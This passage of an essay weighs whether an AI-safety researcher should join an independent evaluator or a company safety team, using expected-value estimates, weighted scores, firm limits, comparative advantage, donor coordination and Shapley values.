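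### How shares and colleagues affect judgement

Shares can also change what a person believes. An employee who owns part of a company gets richer if it grows quickly, so even an honest one has a reason to find its safety plans adequate. People who spend every day with colleagues who trust the company will also hear its side more often, and may come to trust it too.

Suppose that before joining, a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the company does more good than harm. After a year they form an opinion, which is more or less reliable depending on how much pay and colleagues influence them. With invented rates, Bayes' rule gives these results:

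| Researcher | Approves if the company is good | Approves if it is harmful | Chance it is good, if they approve | Chance it is good, if they disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Influenced | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |

A researcher under this influence would probably approve anyway, so their approval means little. Their disapproval is better evidence than an independent researcher's because they reached it despite the influence, which is a reason to take resignations by well-paid employees seriously. But people also leave because of quarrels, exhaustion or better offers, and some may exaggerate their disagreement to explain the move.

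Outsiders have similar biases. A METR researcher who turned down valuable shares has a motive to believe that the companies are dangerous and that independent evaluation matters. People who own AI shares through ordinary investments also have a conflict of interest, as Carlsmith points out, though an employee who influences safety decisions can affect the value of their shares much more directly.

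As a precaution, a person can write down before joining what would make them leave, and ask a friend outside the company to hold them to it. They can also sell their shares when the rules allow, or commit them to charity, although they may still hesitate to do something that would reduce what the charity gets. Carlsmith had published his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic, so he and his readers can see how those views change. He didn't promise to keep them, since he might learn something there that gives him a good reason to change his mind.

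He also settled the rules on speaking publicly before he accepted. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his own work there, but he can write about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications staff informally updated about planned writing on AI. He still expected some pressure, and said he would consider being unable to publish as he wished a strong reason to leave. Other applicants may not be able to negotiate such terms, but they can ask for the rules in writing, including those that would apply after they left.

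### Fit, skills and 80,000 Hours' advice

Personal fit can outweigh many of these general differences. Carlsmith's background suits him better to writing a constitution for an AI than to investigating accidents, and Benton's experience at Anthropic is especially valuable to an evaluator. Someone who would be excellent at METR but only competent at Anthropic, or the reverse, may be able to choose between them without settling every argument about AI companies.

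The skills gained from a job matter more at the start of a career, because junior employees usually have little direct effect and many years to use what they learn. 80,000 Hours considers frontier AI companies among the best places to gain knowledge, contacts and a respected name on a CV. It also warns that governments and independent evaluators may distrust applicants who have worked at one, particularly if they still own shares in it. METR hired Benton and Engels, which suggests that having worked at a company is not by itself a serious obstacle there.

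In the 2024 version of its advice, 80,000 Hours favours roles in safety research, AI governance, information security, and designing policies for releasing models safely. It is much more doubtful about the great majority of jobs, from research on more powerful models to marketing, because they mainly help the company grow. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work if one of its primary effects is to speed up transformative AI, though it allows exceptions. It thinks a good role can reduce risk even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall, and it wants people in these jobs to keep checking whether their work is harmful.

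When 80,000 Hours revised its June 2023 article in August 2024, it had to take account of what had happened in between. The companies had written the first policies for handling dangerous models, which strengthened the case that a careful company can influence its competitors. But safety-minded staff had also resigned from OpenAI that spring, and its non-disparagement agreements had become public. 80,000 Hours cited those agreements to warn that a job can restrict people after they leave. It had also surveyed people with relevant expertise twice more, and noted that there were many more promising jobs outside the companies than before.

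That last change has since gone much further. METR can now offer both a salary close to a company's and the chance to work on a company's own models, so a researcher who turns down Anthropic gives up less money and access than they would have in 2024. The warnings about speaking freely also need updating, because Korbak's account of his dismissal concerns what a current employee told an evaluator the company had invited in. Anyone who expects to talk to evaluators as part of a company job should ask exactly what they may share and who decides when the answer is unclear.

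## Combining the criteria into a decision

The criteria often favour different jobs. A company team may give a researcher better access to models, while an independent evaluator may need the researcher more and do less to speed up AI development. People can combine these criteria in one expected-value estimate, add up weighted scores, or set firm limits that no benefit can outweigh. Each method has weaknesses, so it helps to try more than one.

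### One expected-value estimate

Suppose a researcher has offers from an independent evaluator and from a safety team at an AI company. The figures in this example are invented and don't describe METR or Anthropic. One unit is the good the researcher would do in a year at the evaluator if companies used all of the researcher's work.

At the evaluator, the runner-up would do 70% as well, and companies use 30% of the results. At the company, the runner-up would do 90% as well, but the company uses 60% of its team's results, and better access to models and computing power triples everyone's output. The researcher therefore adds

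evaluator: (1 − 0.7) × 0.3 = 0.09

company: (1 − 0.9) × 0.6 × 3 = 0.18

The company post is better unless the researcher does more than 0.09 units of harm there, for example by speeding up the AI race. If the company's runner-up would do 95% as well, the company figure falls to 0.09 and the posts tie even if the researcher does no harm. That tie is hard to rule out, because few people can judge a stranger's ability to within five percentage points.

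The calculation also assumes that each employer would otherwise fill its post and that the runner-up would do nothing useful elsewhere. If the evaluator would otherwise leave its post empty, the researcher adds the full 0.3 units there and should choose it. A 43% chance of that post staying empty makes the two options equal. But the company post is so productive that even a 5% chance of it staying empty adds 0.08 units to the company option.

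A careful estimate gives each factor a range instead of a single number. If the factors are independent, multiplying their averages gives the right expected value. If they aren't, it can mislead. Suppose the teams with the best access also attract the best runners-up. The company's access is equally likely to multiply output by 5, with a runner-up who would do 95% as well, or by 1, with a runner-up who would do 85% as well. The averages are still 3 and 90%, but the expected gain is

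0.6 × (0.5 × 0.05 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.15 × 1) = 0.12

which is a third less than 0.18.

Expected-value estimates are least reliable when they omit or badly misjudge a factor. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) illustrates this with the economist Robin Hanson's case for having one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival. The argument depends on ten propositions all being true, and Hanson gave each a probability of 50 to 80%. If the correct probability for just one were 1 in 100,000, his result would be at least 50,000 times too high.

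GiveWell prefers to make final decisions by what it calls cluster thinking, which means looking at the choice from several perspectives, seeing which option each one favours, and limiting the influence of any perspective that is very uncertain. The researcher might find that the calculation favours the company, while the company's broken promises and the advice of former employees favour the evaluator. If the calculation is uncertain, a result that the company is 100 times better would then get no more weight than a result that it is twice as good.

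GiveWell defends cluster thinking partly by pointing out that good forecasting systems combine several models. That is weaker support than it seems, because those systems average predictions, whereas cluster thinking weighs recommendations. Cluster thinking is also hard to explain to others, and it can ignore a difference that really is enormous. The last problem matters less when the choice is between two groups working to prevent the same catastrophe.

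### Weighted scores

Someone who distrusts a single formula can score each job from 0 to 100 on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. British civil servants use a version of this, and *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) explains how to choose the weights. A criterion's weight should depend on how much the options differ on it as well as on how important it is. A researcher with debts can care a lot about base pay and still give it a low weight when both employers offer about the same.

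Small changes in the weights can change which option scores highest. In the guidance's example, one option leads another by 85 to 78.5. Raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others by five percentage points each, puts the second option ahead by 83 to 82.5. When this happens, the options are close and neither score should settle the decision.

Adding scores also lets a strength make up for a weakness that should be decisive. Excellent research that nobody will use might score 100 for quality and 0 for use, an average of 50. It would beat research that scores 45 on both, even though only the second does any good. *The Three Axes of Success* (Chen, 2026) avoids this by multiplying the factors that make up a job's social impact: the problem's scale, its neglectedness, how easily people can make progress on it, and personal fit. Chen scores general climate advocacy at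 5, 1, 2 and 2, and an internship in AI interpretability at 5, 3, 3 and 4. Adding gives 10 and 15, but multiplying gives 20 and 180. Chen then takes a weighted sum of social impact, pay and independence, which is reasonable because a person may willingly accept a little less of one for more of another.

Scores are most useful for shortening a long list. The British guidance doesn't allow them to replace a cost-benefit comparison once only a few options remain. A researcher with twenty possible employers could use scores to pick three, then estimate what they would add at each.

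### Firm limits

A firm limit rules out a job or an action whatever its benefits. For example, someone might refuse any work that mainly makes AI more capable. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against careers that directly cause significant harm, even when the benefits seem to outweigh it, because people tend to overestimate those benefits and overlook damage to their reputation and character. The work may also violate someone's rights, and there is often a harmless job that is nearly as good.

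A limit can also apply even when someone else would do the harm anyway. An expected-value estimate counts only the harm a person adds beyond what their replacement would do. Under many moral rules, however, a duty not to cause harm can be stronger than a duty to prevent others from causing it.

80,000 Hours allows exceptions when the benefits are much larger than the harm. Its rough impression is that many philosophers would want them to be about 100 times larger, though some would accept 10 and others would demand over 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times might be enough. In the two-job example, the company post's benefit of 0.18 would justify these amounts of harm:

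| Required ratio of benefit to harm | Most harm allowed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.0018 |

Speeding up the race is a side effect of most safety research, so the first two rows apply to this post. The rough estimate from Gan's model put a safety researcher's harm at about a fifth of the benefit, which would be 0.036 here, so the post would only just pass at a ratio of 5. 80,000 Hours adds that its ratios are for people who know how large the benefits and harms are, so anyone unsure should be more cautious.

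Firm limits work badly for risks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, nobody can avoid every action that might kill an innocent person, since even driving a friend to the airport might. A rule could forbid only risks above some threshold, but any threshold looks arbitrary, and small risks add up. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has an independent one in 10,000 chance of making a catastrophic mistake. A rule against risks above one in 1,000 would permit all of them to work, although together they create a risk of almost 10%.

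A limit works better when it concerns conduct people can recognise, such as helping to conceal a test result, than when it depends on a difference they can't detect, such as whether their work carries a 0.1% or a 0.2% risk of disaster. Limits can also work alongside the other methods. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes setting an absolute minimum for each criterion and eliminating the options that fall short before scoring the rest. The researcher could likewise remove any job that crosses a limit and then estimate the value of those left.

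### Questions for the two employers

The researcher can't investigate everything before the offers expire, so they should start with whatever could change the choice. This table varies one number at a time, with invented ranges:

| Quantity | First guess | Value at which the posts tie | Plausible range | Company's lead across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the company's runner-up would do | 90% | 95% | 80% to 97% | +0.27 to −0.04 |
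| Harm from the company post | 0 | 0.09 | 0 to 0.15 | +0.09 to −0.06 |
| How much company access multiplies output | 3 | 1.5 | 2 to 5 | +0.03 to +0.21 |
| Share of the company team's results used | 60% | 30% | 40% to 80% | +0.03 to +0.15 |
| How well the evaluator's runner-up would do | 70% | 40% | 50% to 85% | +0.03 to +0.14 |
| Share of the evaluator's results used | 30% | 60% | 10% to 50% | +0.15 to +0.03 |

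Only the company's runner-up and the harm can reverse the result by themselves. The researcher should therefore ask the company what the runner-up would do less well, and how many months it would wait for the researcher before hiring the runner-up instead. To judge the harm, the researcher could ask which of the team's recent methods made a product more capable or easier to sell, and whether managers ever move safety staff to other work. The best questions for the evaluator are how long the post has been open and what will happen to it if the researcher says no.

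80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* suggests asking an employer what annual donation it would value as much as hiring the applicant. This may work at a nonprofit, but a company with billions in cash has no use for the donation. The article also suggests asking what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job. If the company's runner-up, once turned down, would do work worth 0.3 units at another safety group, taking the company post adds 0.48 units instead of 0.18.

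Both employers want to hire the researcher and may flatter them, which is harder to do if the researcher asks for examples of what each team's work has changed. The evaluator could name a finding that led a company to change a model, and the company team could name a result that delayed a release. Former employees can say whether those examples are typical.

### When other people are choosing too

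If a popular career guide ranked the company post first, more good people would apply for it. Suppose the company's runner-up would then do 98% as well as the researcher, while the evaluator, with fewer applicants, had a runner-up who would do only 50% as well. The researcher would now add 0.036 units by taking the company post and 0.15 by taking the evaluator post, so the guide's ranking, though correct when written, would have become wrong because enough people followed it.

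People who know each other's plans can do better by comparing combinations. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Carlie and Dave, who would have these effects in two kinds of work:

| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, both should do it, for a total of 11 units. If each kind of work has only one useful post, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, because 7 + 1 is more than 2 + 4. Dave is worse at research than Carlie, and worse at it than he is at outreach, but he has a *comparative advantage* in it because moving him from outreach to research loses 3 units, whereas moving Carlie would lose 5.

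80,000 Hours used this reasoning in its early days. Benjamin Todd and a man called Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive.

Comparative advantage matters only if the other person will respond to what the first one chooses. If Dave will take the outreach post whatever Carlie does, and the post doesn't need a second person, she should do research. Most applicants don't know who the other candidates are. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends starting with the job in which a person would do the most good by themselves, and changing that choice only if there is evidence about what others can do.

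Employees who want their companies to slow down have a harder coordination problem, since anyone who stops work alone may lose their job and achieve little. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a conditional pledge, run through a website that would verify where signers work and publish only the number of signers at each company, without naming the companies. Once enough people had signed, the website would reveal their names and the pledge would take effect. Signers could then take leave or refuse all work except safety research. This would remove the risk of acting alone, but signers would have to trust whoever held the list.

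### Donors who wait for one another

Donors with similar tastes have a reason to hide their plans. Suppose Alice and Bob would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob is about to give, she can keep her money for something else, and the same is true for Bob if he learns that Alice is about to give. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) calls this the giver's dilemma and suggests that they tell each other the truth and pay half each.

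GiveWell once thought the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a charity that treats parasitic worms, should raise $6.3 million. A donor told GiveWell about a planned $1 million gift to the charity, but wanted it to raise as much as $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the gift, it would have directed $1 million less to the charity, and the gift would have added nothing. If the donor had kept quiet, the total would have been $7.3 million. GiveWell chose the midpoint, $6.8 million, so half of the gift was extra money for the charity. In *Shapley Values II*, Sempere (2020) thinks this may have been too harsh on the donor.

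Large funders sometimes pay only a fixed share of a funding gap and leave the rest to others. The economist Nageeb Ali told Open Philanthropy (2016) that this was defensible, partly because the funder doesn't have to negotiate with every small donor. Karnofsky, quoted in *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, gave another reason, guessing that the other donors' money would have gone to less useful things if the large funder had paid for everything. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that this treats the other donors as opponents before they have done anything uncooperative, and that a very large funder's fair share may be over 80%. Leaving part of a gap open may also just postpone the problem, since the funder can give less next year if small donors fill it.

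A small donor to AI safety who worries that Coefficient Giving will do this can ask a group what its funders have promised, or support a good project that Coefficient Giving has turned down.

Small donors also waste effort when they all research the same groups. In a donor lottery, 100 people might each put in $1,000, and one of them, picked at random, decides where all $100,000 goes. Each still directs $1,000 on average, but only the winner has to do the research, and the larger sum makes weeks of it worthwhile. Carl Shulman proposed the idea in 2016 and ran the first lottery with Paul Christiano early the next year. According to *Donor lotteries*, a draw in January 2023 had a prize of $2 million.

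EA Funds' *Why you should give to a donor lottery this Giving Season* recommends entering only if the donor, or someone they trust, would spend more time on the decision after winning. A commenter on the post said that donors with an unusual idea nobody else is likely to fund should support it directly. In *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, the blogger jefftk (2022) says he thinks lotteries do slightly more harm than good, because friends who ask where a donor gave may conclude that the donor gambled the money away. He once had enough to give to justify long research, but the research he did never changed his mind. He also thinks lotteries were more useful in 2016, when fewer people worked full-time on choosing grants. His objections are strongest for donors who would just follow a professional's advice after winning.

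### Sharing credit

When several people are necessary for a result, each can truthfully say that it would not have happened without them. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 in the joint project, so both may prefer it, even though the separate projects would produce 20 units in total.

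The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total. It imagines the participants joining in every possible order, and gives each person the average of what they add when they join:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(those already present and i) − v(those already present)]

v is the value a group can produce, and φᵢ is person i's share of it, called the Shapley value. In the joint project, Alice adds nothing if she joins first and 15 if she joins second, so her share is the average, 7.5. Her share from a separate project is 10. If both people choose the option with the higher Shapley value, they produce the higher total.

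Sempere also applies the method to hiring. Suppose an organisation has one post worth 100 units and several equally good applicants who would otherwise do nothing. No applicant has any counterfactual impact, because another would do the job just as well. With three applicants, the organisation gets 75 units of credit and each applicant gets 8.33. With seven, the organisation gets 87.5 and each applicant about 1.8. (Sempere's figures for seven applicants, 85.71 and 2.38, are really those for six.)

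The objection is that a person making a decision needs to know what will change, not who deserves credit. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back. If Alice joins him, the world gains 15 units. If she funds a separate project, it gains only 10, because the joint project fails. If she compared Shapley values, 7.5 for joining and 10 for the separate project, she would make the worse choice. If Bob hasn't decided yet, they can talk and compare the totals of 15 and 20 without dividing credit.

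The shares also depend on how people count the participants. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary agencies. Shapley values may be useful for sharing out a prize or judging past contributions, but the researcher choosing a job should use counterfactual impact and consider how other people will respond.

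### Trials and the cost of reversing a choice

A trial is worth more when the person has a good alternative if it fails. In the two-job example, someone who learns after a year that the company job is doing no good and spends the next three years at the evaluator gains 3 × 0.09, or 0.27 units. Moving is worthwhile only if the move itself loses less than that.

An applicant who joins a company and later wants to move to an evaluator may spend months searching, lose shares, and find that the evaluator has filled its post or distrusts people from companies. Before joining, they can ask the evaluator whether it would consider them again in a year. They might also learn about the company at less risk through a short contract, or by joining METR's team inside Anthropic. Donors can try out a project more easily, by giving for one year and renewing the grant if the work is good.

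Resigning doesn't undo all the effects of a job. For example, a researcher who discovers a way to make training more efficient can't take the discovery back by leaving. *What if AI safety employees unionised* also includes the point that people who resign lose all their bargaining power with their former employer. A scientist whom executives want to keep might therefore do better to demand a specific change first, while still being ready to leave.

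People also need a reason to reconsider. In *When would you leave Anthropic notes*, the blogger lovkush describes suggesting that researchers publish what would make them quit. The reply was that they would copy a standard statement with no consequences. lovkush then proposed that they state every six months that they have weighed the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave. They could copy that too, but a fixed date at least prompts them to compare the job with what is available now, not only with what was available when they joined.

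### If advanced AI comes soon or late

In May 2026 Benjamin Todd told Qureshi that some of the forecasters with the best records saw about a 10% chance that AI would automate AI research that year. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Todd also considers slower possibilities, including a decades-long plateau.

People who expect advanced AI soon have less reason to choose long training. Suppose a three-year doctorate would triple what a person achieves each year, but their work stops mattering once AI does the research. If that happens in T years, they achieve T units by starting work now and 3 × (T − 3) by doing the doctorate first, so the doctorate is better only if T is more than 4.5. A three-month course that makes them 20% more productive is better than starting work now if T is more than 1.5.

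Someone who accepts Clark's 60% doesn't have to plan for the short case alone. Suppose there is a 60% chance that T is 2 and a 40% chance that it is 10. The expected totals are

work now: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2

train first: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 21 = 8.4

The doctorate still comes out ahead, because it does so much better if AI comes late. But work done just before advanced AI arrives may be especially valuable, since it could affect the systems that matter most. If each year's work in the short case were worth four times as much, starting now would come out ahead, 8.8 to 8.4.

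The answer also depends on career stage. Todd contrasts a new graduate with a senior government official, who has far more influence today. The official has more reason to act as if AI will come soon, while the graduate is in a better position to prepare for a later date. It would be a mistake for everyone to prepare for the same date, because AI might come at a time nobody prepared for.

For the researcher with two offers, a short timeline leaves less time to recover from a bad choice. It favours work that developers can use within months, which helps the company post because its results reach products faster, but it also makes any speed-up more harmful. A longer timeline gives governments time to pass laws that make companies respond to outside evaluations. If such laws raised the share of the evaluator's results that companies use from 30% to 60%, the evaluator post would add 0.18 units,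 the same as the company post before subtracting harm.
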